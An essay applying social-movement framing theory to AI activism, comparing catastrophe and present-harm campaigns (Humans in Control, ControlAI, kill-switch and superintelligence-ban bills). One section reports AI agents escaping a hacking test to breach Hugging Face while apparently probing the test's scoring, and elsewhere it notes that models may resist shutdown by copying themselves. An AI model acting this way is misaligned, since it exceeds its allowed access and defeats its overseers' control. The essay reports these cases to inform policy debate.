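# Master frames for AI: uniting concern about catastrophe with concern about present harms

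## What would a single frame for AI concerns have to do?

Campaigners who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have two broad sets of concerns. One is catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human power over the future. The other is present harms, which AI already causes or many people feel it causes, such as harm to children, job loss, surveillance, fraud and the local effects of data centres. Organisers, most of them in the United States and Britain, have looked for one message that both kinds of campaigner can use. The main candidates are keeping humans in control of AI, holding AI companies accountable, and being "pro-human". Sociologists who study protest call such a message a master frame. Their work gives some idea of what a master frame can do and what drawbacks it has for the groups that adopt it.

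### Two groups of researchers and their quarrel

One example of a present harm is a wrongly refused loan. A bank uses an automated system to score applicants, the system marks down people from one part of town, and the bank refuses credit to people who would have repaid it. The usual example of catastrophic risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or refuse an AI system that acts against their wishes. A company might build a system that pursues goals on its own, get those goals slightly wrong, and find that the system can by then prevent anyone from switching it off.

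Different researchers took up these two problems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, call the two groups Ethics and Alignment, and warn that both labels are stereotypes. Ethics grew out of critical theory and work on algorithmic bias. Alignment has roots in control theory and, at least in the stereotype, is motivated by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and effort.

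The tension between the two concerns was several years old when it reached the newspapers in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on extinction risk from AI, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who were also trying to reduce the dangers of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

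Each group had reasons to distrust the other. Ethics researchers thought that the fear of uncontrollable AI was based on hype. They saw Alignment as a narrow circle of highly educated white men whose influence drew money and regulators' attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Some also said that talk of extinction helped AI companies recruit. Alignment researchers complained that their critics mocked the risk without refuting it, and they thought that working only on bias meant neglecting a far greater danger.

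Bristow and colleagues find a factual disagreement behind the insults. Alignment researchers expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers think the probability of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. A slogan won't settle that disagreement, but the two groups also agree on a good deal: that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously, that competitive pressure and limited accountability lie behind many harms, and that governments need to regulate. This evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns researchers. Campaigns now hope to recruit constituencies, meaning groups with their own interests and members, such as unions, churches and residents near data centres. These groups mostly had no part in the quarrel and may not share either side's grudges.

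### Frames and master frames

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "frame" for a scheme of interpretation that lets people recognise and label what happens around them. Scholars of protest adapted the idea, and *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines collective action frames as "action-oriented sets of beliefs and meanings" that inspire and justify a movement organisation's campaigns. Activists who build such a frame have three tasks.

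Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. People who agree on the problem often disagree about who or what is to blame. Peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s all feared nuclear war but fought bitterly over whether its main cause was the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline or one of the superpowers.

Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. The American movement against the death penalty split over this, with one wing wanting to abolish executions and the other wanting to save its clients' lives one by one.

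Motivational framing gives people a reason to act. The disarmament movement's experience is a warning for anyone who campaigns on the risk of extinction. The more its activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less able they felt to do anything about it. They got around this by talking about duty.

The two groups of AI researchers already disagree about the cause of the trouble. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, Ethics traces it to society and Alignment to an unsolved technical problem. A shared frame would need a cause that both accept. The obvious candidate is the rivalry between AI companies, together with their weak accountability, because both groups already complain about it. A shared remedy is harder to find, because a regulator could end biased credit scoring and still leave companies free to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds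 the best humans at nearly all mental work.

Most frames cover the interests of one group or one set of related problems. A master frame is a general account of what is wrong and what should be done, broad enough for several movements or groups to use for their own causes. Benford and Snow count only a handful, including rights, injustice and environmental justice frames. In their example from Chile, the left's master frame in the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with working-class issues and left no room for feminists. Under the broader "return to democracy" frame of the 1980s, women could mobilise against the state as feminists.

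Some scholars use "master frame" more loosely, to mean the central message of a single organisation or campaign. Benford and Snow object that a message that works for one movement may be useless to another. By their standard, a slogan about AI is not a master frame if only its inventors' supporters repeat it, however broad its wording.

### Two protest campaigns in West Berlin

Gerhards and Rucht (1991), in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, studied two campaigns whose organisers had to unite groups with little in common. In June 1987 about 50,000 people marched in West Berlin against a visit by US President Ronald Reagan, and 140 groups signed the call to march. In September 1988 about 80,000 people marched against the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and 133 groups signed the call. The signatories included orthodox Marxists, Christians, anarchists, sections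 of trade unions, Turkish women and self-help groups of unemployed people. Benford and Snow list Gerhards and Rucht's 1992 journal article on these campaigns among the looser uses of "master frame", since each frame served one campaign.

The organisers of 1988 made a bankers' conference matter even to a neighbourhood association by setting out a causal story in a joint leaflet. They argued that rich countries arrange the world economy for their own profit, and that the IMF and the World Bank enforce this arrangement through the conditions they attach to loans. They said the results included debt and misery in poor countries, environmental destruction, wars, arms sales, the flight of refugees and, in the rich countries themselves, unemployment and cuts in social services.

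Each kind of group could then fit itself into the story. Gerhards and Rucht traced how five of them did so, using one leaflet from each.

- Peace groups argued that injustice destabilises the world and ends in war.
- Ecology groups pointed to the tropical forests that fell to projects financed by the two institutions.
- Women's groups wrote that austerity left women to keep their families alive through extra work, and drove many into prostitution.
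- Trade unionists expected indebted countries to import less, which would cost jobs in Germany.
- Neighbourhood groups had the most local complaint: the police would close streets and disrupt the underground to protect the delegates.

Sociologists call this step frame bridging. It required fairly little of each group, which had to endorse the joint leaflet, usually by a collective decision, and explain to its own members why the subject concerned them. Each group kept its name, its cause and its right to decide on what terms it took part. The organisers had to write a leaflet that everyone could sign, and in 1988 they gave the first draft to four people chosen to represent the range of political views. Even so, some of the most militant groups marched without signing, partly because they did not accept the leaflet's claims.

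How far did the frames reach? Gerhards and Rucht compared the Berlin signatories with a directory of the city's alternative groups.

| Kind of group in West Berlin | Signed against Reagan, 1987 | Signed against the IMF and World Bank, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 33 of 42 | 17 of 27 |
| Third World and international cooperation | 12 of 41 | 21 of 37 |
| Women's | 13 of 125 | 22 of 129 |
| Ecological and anti-nuclear | 6 of 73 | 5 of 75 |
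| Neighbourhood | 4 of 62 | 4 of 56 |

Groups that worked on subjects close to the event joined in large numbers. Fewer than one in ten ecology and neighbourhood groups signed, although the organisers of 1988 had included both in their account. Only 47 groups signed both calls, so most of the first coalition did not join the second. Nearly all the signatories were on the left, because both frames drew on classic left-wing theory. A frame for AI concerns meant to unite church congregations and trade unions would have to bring together groups that are further apart than those either Berlin campaign tried to unite.

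Benford and Snow report that Gerhards and Rucht, in a 1992 article, proposed that a frame covering more problems can address more kinds of group, provided people can see a plausible connection between the problems. The proposal is sensible, but two campaigns are too few to establish it. The 1988 campaign against the IMF had a broader frame than the campaign against Reagan but brought in slightly fewer groups, 22 of them from outside Berlin. Gerhards and Rucht explain that the 1988 organisers started at a disadvantage, because Berliners had protested against Reagan before and knew little about the IMF. But the 1988 organisers also had more money, and the local green party alone paid three people for nine months. Both campaigns could also use a network whose delegates had been meeting since the early 1980s. When the IMF and the World Bank met in Washington in 1989, about fifty people came to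 a parallel meeting in a church, and a small blockade lasted no more than four minutes. Paid organisers and existing contacts may account for much of the mobilisation in Berlin that appears to be due to the frame.

The two leaflets also differ in a way that bears on AI. The 1987 organisers centred theirs on a catastrophe. They said the American government's plans for missile defence in space threatened all of humanity, presented unemployment and social cuts as further costs of the arms race, and demanded a nuclear test ban and the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe. In 1988 the organisers mentioned the destruction of nature in poor countries and the special burden on women, then demanded debt cancellation, disarmament and a new economic order. They made no demand about forests. The ecology groups had put their names to a leaflet that included their grievance but not their remedy,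 and they called for that remedy in a leaflet of their own.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

In early 2024 people in the AI field quarrelled over the phrase "AI safety". For most of the previous decade a small circle had used it for catastrophic risks. By 2024 it could also cover biased algorithms, privacy and the ethnic mix of people in AI-generated images, and the US government's new AI Safety Institute had a mandate ranging from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

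Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction for more than a decade, told the journalist Reed Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair need different names. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) also reports Yudkowsky's guess that people in the field of AI bias were widening the term "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, more mildly advised people to "be more precise about the concerns that you have". He said those worried about deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) should talk about deepfakes. Someone who attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI worried that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI".

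Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the opposite history. She said that academics and the trust and safety teams of technology companies had always used "safety" broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow its meaning when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Bristow and colleagues add a moral objection to the narrow use. If "safety" refers only to extinction, bias in law enforcement does not count as a safety issue even for the people it harms.

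In the political debate, the two sides were partly talking about different harms. The worry about "woke AI" arose from content moderation and diversity. Nelson's examples were young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and she noted that concern about all three had some support in both parties. So how much a campaign suffers politically from broadening depends a good deal on which harms it adds.

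Aguirre's advice is also compatible with a common frame. Stretching a word to cover many problems doesn't identify a cause, a remedy or a reason to act. The Berlin groups, by contrast, kept their separate concerns and connected them through a shared account of the cause. Aguirre's institute later convened the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which brings many concerns together in one statement.

### Two tests

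A frame meant to unite these concerns has to pass two tests. The first is which constituencies join. A group's name on a list is weak evidence that it has joined, as the small overlap between the two Berlin coalitions suggests. Explaining the cause to its own members in its own words is better evidence, and committing staff or money is better still.

The second test is whether catastrophe-specific demands survive. These are policy demands that campaigners make mainly because of catastrophic risk, such as a ban on superintelligence until its developers have shown it to be safe. A rough check is whether someone who thinks loss of control is impossible would still want the measure. That person might well want audits of hiring software but would have much less reason to want the ban. A demand can survive or disappear in the texts a coalition signs, the campaigns it runs and the laws it gets.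 Absorption happens when such demands get lost in a general complaint about technology companies, and some people who fear a catastrophe expect this to happen in any broad coalition.

An invented case shows how a frame can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a nurses' union, a parents' association, a council of churches, the neighbours of a planned data centre and a small group worried about extinction form a coalition in an American state, called Our Say on AI. Their founding statement makes five demands, the fifth of which is a ban on superintelligence. Eleven thousand people come to the first rally, where the speakers talk about chatbots that befriend children and about electricity bills, because the crowd came to hear about those subjects. The fifth demand appears on one banner. The next spring, the legislature passes a law that requires age checks for chatbots and makes data centres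 report their water use. The frame easily passes the first test, because the union, the parents, the churches and the neighbours all joined and worked. It fails the other because the ban barely featured in the campaign and was left out of the law. If the extinction group had written alone, its letter might have asked only for the ban, but it might have been signed by forty computer scientists and no nurses, parents or pastors.

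## What does "keep humans in control" ask for?

The slogan "keep humans in control" is easy to agree with. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, likely voters preferred human control to fast, lightly regulated AI by 8 to 1. Part of the appeal is that people mean different things by control. A worker who wants a manager rather than a program to decide whether she keeps her job could support the slogan, and so could a researcher who fears that nobody will be able to switch off a future system, but they would ask a legislature for very different laws.

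### Three meanings of control

In the most everyday sense, humans are in control when a person can overrule a machine's decision about someone. In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving a firing decision to AI alone. A delivery company's software, for example, might rank drivers by speed and mark one for dismissal because she spent a morning helping a customer who had collapsed. A manager could hear her explanation and keep her on. Without that review, her complaint would be that no person had to answer for the decision, even though the software works as the company intended and anyone could unplug it. The review helps her only if the manager actually reads the case.

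Control can also mean that an operator can shut down a system already in use. In July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* adds that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from such a model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day.

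The most demanding meaning concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Here humanity is in control only if it can refuse to build, or stop building, systems more capable than itself. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a federal Department of AI and, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports, punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out two separate measures in the House version:

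- A pause on developing any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ calculations, until the new department has its full staff and has written safety rules.
- A ban on AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

Both chambers sent the bill to committee, and neither has passed it.

Only the ban on superintelligence is clearly specific to catastrophe, because the case for it mostly depends on fear of extinction. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible can still want a manager to review dismissals. They also have good reasons to want an off switch, because an AI system that is faulty or used by criminals could do great damage without resisting its operators. Lieu and Moran justify their bill by catastrophic harm, and people who fear extinction will probably welcome it, but the case for it doesn't depend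 on that fear. The pause falls in between, since a union that cares only about jobs might support it to slow job losses.

People who fear loss of control have another reason not to settle for an off switch. A switch works only if the system does not stop people from using it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models may resist a shutdown, for instance by copying themselves to other computers. A legislature could therefore pass both the California rule and the Kill Switch Act and still let companies build a system that neither law could restrain.

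A refusal has its own difficulty because lawmakers must describe the forbidden system before it exists. The American bill defines its pause by an amount of computing, which a regulator can check in advance but which is only a rough guide to danger. It defines its ban by what the system can do, which is closer to the actual worry but harder to establish before someone has built the system.

### The breach of Hugging Face

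In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected, contained and announced the intrusion. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI took about a week to notice the escape. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

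Campaigners could now point to a real case of a developer's systems acting outside their limits, where before they had mostly had to ask people to imagine one. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) ties it directly to the incident. In Britain, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns with the group ControlAI, told Ahmed that dangers like this one should be at the centre of public debate. She also complained that she had to scroll far down her news to find any report of it.

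The breach supports some demands better than others. People noticed the agents and stopped them, so it is good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of their systems and that somebody needs a reliable way to stop them. It is weaker evidence for a ban. A campaigner for a ban must also argue that a much more capable system would have stayed hidden or resisted, which the breach alone cannot establish. Nor does the breach perfectly fit the Kill Switch Act. As Tom's Hardware describes the bill, the government could order a shutdown when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies in the breach, was still in testing.

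### Humans in Control

The American volunteer organisation Humans in Control is built around the frame. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, became executive director in August. Its three ground rules are that AI should help people instead of replacing them, that companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI that people cannot control. The first rule gives workers a reason to join, and the second gives one to anyone hurt by a product, but only the third leads to a demand specific to catastrophe.

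That demand is the group's long-term aim. The group wants a verifiable international agreement barring any company or country from developing superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. Its nearer goal is to make the winner of the 2028 presidential election more likely to take executive action on AI safeguards in early 2029.

Humans in Control is recruiting in states likely to vote early in the 2028 primaries, the contests in which American parties choose their candidates. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. The group plans for the volunteers to attend candidates' events later and ask what each candidate would do about AI. It argues that candidates in a competitive primary are still working out their positions and that even modest organising in an early state can get a lot of attention. *The 2028 presidential primaries could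 be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay supporting this strategy, adds that every candidate will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the real choice comes in the primaries.

Candidates have been reluctant so far. In August 2026 Axios (2026) asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Sanders' call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", which is almost word for word the group's own rule. Only one answered the question directly, about half did not reply, and none endorsed halting the technology. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, said a pause was fine, "but then what?", and then talked about the electricity supply. Several others talked about data centres, on which they had taken or changed positions. The answers suggest that politicians can respond to public anger about AI for quite some time without addressing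 loss of control.

The midterm elections on 3 November, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, changed the mood somewhat. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Voters had also turned against data centres, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes this backlash largely to electricity prices and noise, so those votes should not be counted as support for her ban.

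Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Democratic strategists now see AI regulation as an advantage over Donald Trump. One of their groups, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million on the midterms and is putting another $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI. This helps Humans in Control because candidates will need a position on AI, but it also threatens the group's plan to win trust in both parties. If control of AI becomes a Democratic cause, its volunteers will have a harder time at Republican events. Some Republicans, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have distanced themselves from Trump's approach, so the issue has not yet split cleanly along party lines.

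Humans in Control says its training connects harm to children, job loss and mass surveillance to catastrophic risks. It links them mainly by arguing that the companies developing AI should not make decisions of this size on their own. Like the Berlin organisers, it traces both kinds of harm to a shared cause, and some voters also put the two worries together. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress describes talking about fuel and fertiliser prices with a 73-year-old watermelon grower, who then asked about "rogue bots" that might kill everybody. Parents the candidate met asked about addiction and self-harm, and teachers asked which skills were still worth teaching. These are one politician's anecdotes, and the same essay says that most people experience AI as a force that makes their existing troubles worse.

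The link has a weak point, however, because "humans are losing control" poorly describes a chatbot designed to keep teenagers talking. The company fully controls that chatbot, and the harm comes from what the company chose to do. In a loss of control, the company cannot make its system do what it wants. "The companies decide too much" covers both cases. Parents who join because of the chatbot may reasonably conclude that a better-designed product would solve their problem.

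Humans in Control is unusually frank about this and other ways it could fail:

- In-person organising may grow too slowly to matter by 2028.
- People may care about current harms and have no wish to organise around loss of control.
- Volunteers may campaign for policies that do nothing about the risks that worry the group.
- The group may fail to win trust across party lines.
- Politics or the technology may develop in ways it does not expect.

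Two of these, the lack of interest in loss of control and the drift towards other policies, amount to absorption. The group guards against drift with training, written agreements with volunteers and clear public statements of its aims. These may keep leaders on message, but they have less influence on someone who comes to one meeting and then writes to a council about a data centre.

On 14 November 2026, volunteers were to give a presentation on AI risks in towns around the country as part of a national day of action called "AI Reality Check". The listing for one New Hampshire event, Humans in Control's *AI Reality Check*, invited neighbours to hear what AI means for "our jobs, our kids, and our future" and what they could do to keep humans in control. It did not mention superintelligence or an international agreement. The presentation was also billed as covering AI's risks, so the listing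 is weak evidence of what it left out, but newcomers would have arrived expecting to talk about work and children. Public results of the day are hard to find. Attendance figures would reveal little about success anyway, because the group judges itself by whether volunteers stay, take on responsibility and keep teams going without much help from staff.

### ControlAI

ControlAI is a non-profit that works mainly in Britain and also in the United States, Canada and Germany. It formed in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and spent the first half of 2024 campaigning against deepfakes. Since March 2025 its main campaign has been about superintelligence. Its staff ask lawmakers for meetings and tell them plainly that AI could cause human extinction. According to ControlAI (2026), they had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United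 States by March 2026.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment, counts 125 British parliamentarians who had signed the group's campaign statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The group had held a little over 160 meetings, most of them with people who had not known it before. By the end of July, Ahmed put the number of parliamentary supporters at more than 125. Ordinary supporters had played a small part. The more than 200,000 people on the group's mailing list, about a quarter of them British, have sent over 10,000 emails to lawmakers and others. The assessment attributes perhaps five to ten signatures to those emails.

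Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commit to less than the group wants. The statement warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not a ban. The group's Canadian statement, summarised in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

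On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They included 15 former ministers and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. That is slightly fewer than the 93 Westminster politicians who had backed the milder statement four months earlier, although the two lists need not contain the same people.

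The bill defines the AI it covers by its ability to escape human control. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI*, it would cover AI able to cause serious damage to national security because it can displace, subvert or get around the human authorities responsible. It would also monitor and restrict steps towards such a system, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

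ControlAI has kept the same central demand from its briefings through to the text of a bill. Andrea Miotti, who leads the group, is just as direct in the press, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act now and not wait for "another warning shot". Keeping to one demand has been easier for ControlAI than for Humans in Control, because ControlAI has not tried to recruit unions, churches or parents' associations, which would bring demands of their own. Its supporters are individual politicians from many parties. They can put a bill before Parliament, but few of them can mobilise members to defend it when the government rejects it.

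### Whose control?

Even in Westminster, supporters of the campaign do not all mean the same thing by control. Sobel told MPs that "we need to take back control", a phrase British listeners know from the campaign to leave the European Union. Berger told Ahmed that Britain relied completely on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include serious investment in British AI as well as recognition that superintelligence is a security threat. Control over AI then also means control by Britain, which a country can pursue by building more AI.

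The general objection is that "humans in control" leaves open which humans. If a company built a superintelligence that did exactly what five executives told it to do, those five could overrule it, shut it down or decide not to build its successor. Humans would be in control, but everyone except those five might have permanently lost any say over the future. A government with such a system would also satisfy the slogan, and could be worse, because it would no longer need soldiers willing to follow orders or workers willing to turn up.

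The British campaign Pull the Plug makes "whose control?" its main question. Its slogan is also the title of *Let People Control AI*, which attacks large technology companies' undemocratic control of AI. The group invited anyone concerned about AI to march through London on 5 December 2026. In its call to march, it complains of surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and damage to the environment, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Asking "whose control?" gives people with present grievances a strong reason to join, but it does not by itself produce a demand about catastrophe.

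Supporters of a ban can reply that, as Sobel told Parliament, nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, so the first danger is that it will obey no one. A ban would also stop the five executives while it lasted.

This reply works only until somebody solves the technical problem. Humans in Control would lift its prohibition once there is strong scientific evidence that people can control superintelligence, which is when the question of who controls it becomes urgent. More than 800 prominent people signed a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met. According to a guest commentary by one of the signatories for the British defence think tank RUSI, scientists must agree that superintelligence can be safe, and there must be widespread public consent. The ​consent condition meets the objection, at least in principle, because a private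 owner of an obedient machine would still need the public's permission. Humans in Control could add this condition to its own aim without losing anything. One of the donors quoted on its fundraising page already wants the future of AI decided democratically and not by a few billionaires.

The question also applies to the off switch. Under the Kill Switch Act, a cabinet member appointed by the president could order a company to slow or stop its AI. That may not reassure a voter who distrusts whoever is in office.

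### When companies adopt the slogan

AI companies, too, can promise to keep humans in control. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

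A company that keeps these promises can truthfully say that humans control its systems, but those humans are its own staff. The accord is more than a promise of good intentions because it lets an external auditor look. But if the auditor warned that a new system was uncontrollable and the company went ahead anyway, the accord would give nobody the legal power to stop it. Campaigners can respond by asking who outside the company can block a system. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for independent overseers who can prohibit a system and override its developer. The Hugging Face breach supports the case for outside oversight, because the victim raised the alarm before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

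The accord's name causes campaigners another problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump decided AI had a branding problem and renamed the whole technology "Super Intelligence". Campaigners had used nearly the same word for one kind of future system, which they wanted to ban while leaving most AI alone. Americans who learn the word from Trump may now think a ban on superintelligence would ban chatbots, or that six companies have already agreed to deal with the matter.

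## Can a demand for accountable AI companies cover a catastrophe?

A company can have full control of its systems and still expose millions of strangers to risks they never agreed to. Campaigners for accountability object to this and want AI companies to answer to someone outside the company for the risks they create, by paying for damage, opening their systems to inspection or getting permission first. Many also argue that present harms and catastrophic risk have the same cause, which is that companies impose risks on other people without answering for them. If they are right, a union that fights automated firing and a researcher who fears extinction have the same opponent and could make many of the same demands.

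### One cause for two kinds of harm

Gideon Futerman, whose field was solar geoengineering, set out this argument shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He argues that harmful AI is not inevitable. Developers give a system its abilities and its power, so both kinds of harm would end if they stopped building such systems and people stopped using them. A few companies choose to continue, deciding for everyone else.

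Futerman then argues that the disagreement over how capable AI will become hardly matters for politics. If AI stays stupid, companies will use the promise of human-level machines to excuse the damage their faulty products do, and a stupid system connected to nuclear weapons could still kill a great many people. If superintelligence is close, companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases he wants campaigners to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and introduce public scrutiny. He suggests methods such as limits on computing power, competition law, lawsuits and protest.

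Alex McCoy leads work with the left at the American advocacy group Humans First. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he describes jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres as "symptoms" of a disease, which he identifies as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who are gathering enormous power in their companies. He expects people to turn out for protests about the symptoms, and he tells campaigners who fear extinction that if they stay away, lawmakers will leave their concerns out. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, similarly wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business". A company depends on its customers, workers and investors, so they can put pressure on it that a researcher with an alarming paper cannot.

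Futerman and McCoy both attack the AI companies, but for different reasons. Futerman's argument depends on the decision to build ever more powerful AI without asking the people it endangers, while McCoy's depends on the companies being owned by billionaires. If a government took over the companies and continued their research, the billionaires would no longer own them, but Futerman's objection would still apply.

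### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users chat with AI versions of real or fictional people. She alleged that a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, shortly before he died by suicide. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) calls the case one of the first U.S. lawsuits against an AI company for allegedly failing to protect children from psychological harm. According to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), Garcia's lawyers repeatedly argued that the company had few, if any, measures in place to protect her son or alert an adult.

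The lawyers also sued Google, arguing that it shared responsibility because of its part in the technology's history. Nolan (2026) explains in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the founders of Character.AI had worked on chatbots at Google and left after it refused to release one. Google rehired them in August 2024 and licensed some of their company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Suing Google also gave the families at least one defendant that could certainly pay.

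Character.AI raised a free-speech defence, but International Business Times UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the court rejected it for some of the claims. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in other states. The filings disclose no terms and contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

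Parents would understandably join a campaign built on such a case. Garcia could name a victim, a product and the people who designed it, and take them to a court with power over them. A parent needs no opinion about superintelligence to think that the company should be held responsible for what happened. The lawsuits may also have changed the product. In October 2025, as they mounted, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, although the families' lawyers doubted how well it would carry this out.

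The settlement also puts other families at a disadvantage. Because no court decided whether the companies were liable, parents suing OpenAI over similar deaths cannot cite a verdict against Character.AI. In the one case where Nolan reports OpenAI's answer, the company denies that its product was responsible.

### The People's AI Action Plan

Unions and consumer groups can make the same demand because of their own complaints. In July 2025, just before the Trump administration published its AI plan, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan. The signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, the teachers' union AFT, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Consumer Federation of America. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan*, a directory entry last changed in March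 2026, gives the number of organisations as more than 130.

Their launch statement blames present harms on technology companies and their lobbyists, who write the rules for their own products. Each group adds its own grievance. The president of National Nurses United objected to hospitals trying out untested technology on patients and using it to cut labour costs. A campaigner from Memphis talked about environmental damage from data centres. The organisers left concrete proposals to the member organisations, much as the Berlin groups kept their own causes under a joint leaflet. This is better evidence of joining than a list of names, at least for the groups that explained themselves.

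The launch statement makes no catastrophe-specific demand. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute is not among the signatories. It comes closest in saying that teachers, workers, health staff, parents and affected communities should drive decisions about AI, including the decision that "some AI technologies are never used at all". A school or hospital could invoke that principle to refuse a product, but applying it to a system that a company trains in its own data centre and never sells would stretch it much further. This isn't quite absorption, because nobody had proposed a catastrophe-specific demand that could then be lost.

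The omission fits the organisers' view of the industry. In *Artificial Power*, AI Now's main report of 2025, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that the question is whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. They think the technology often doesn't work, and that this power does harm either way. They see talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) as a mythology that makes the companies' plans look inevitable. AlgorithmWatch, another critic of the industry, complains in a position paper that treating superintelligence as destiny makes corporate accountability seem less urgent.

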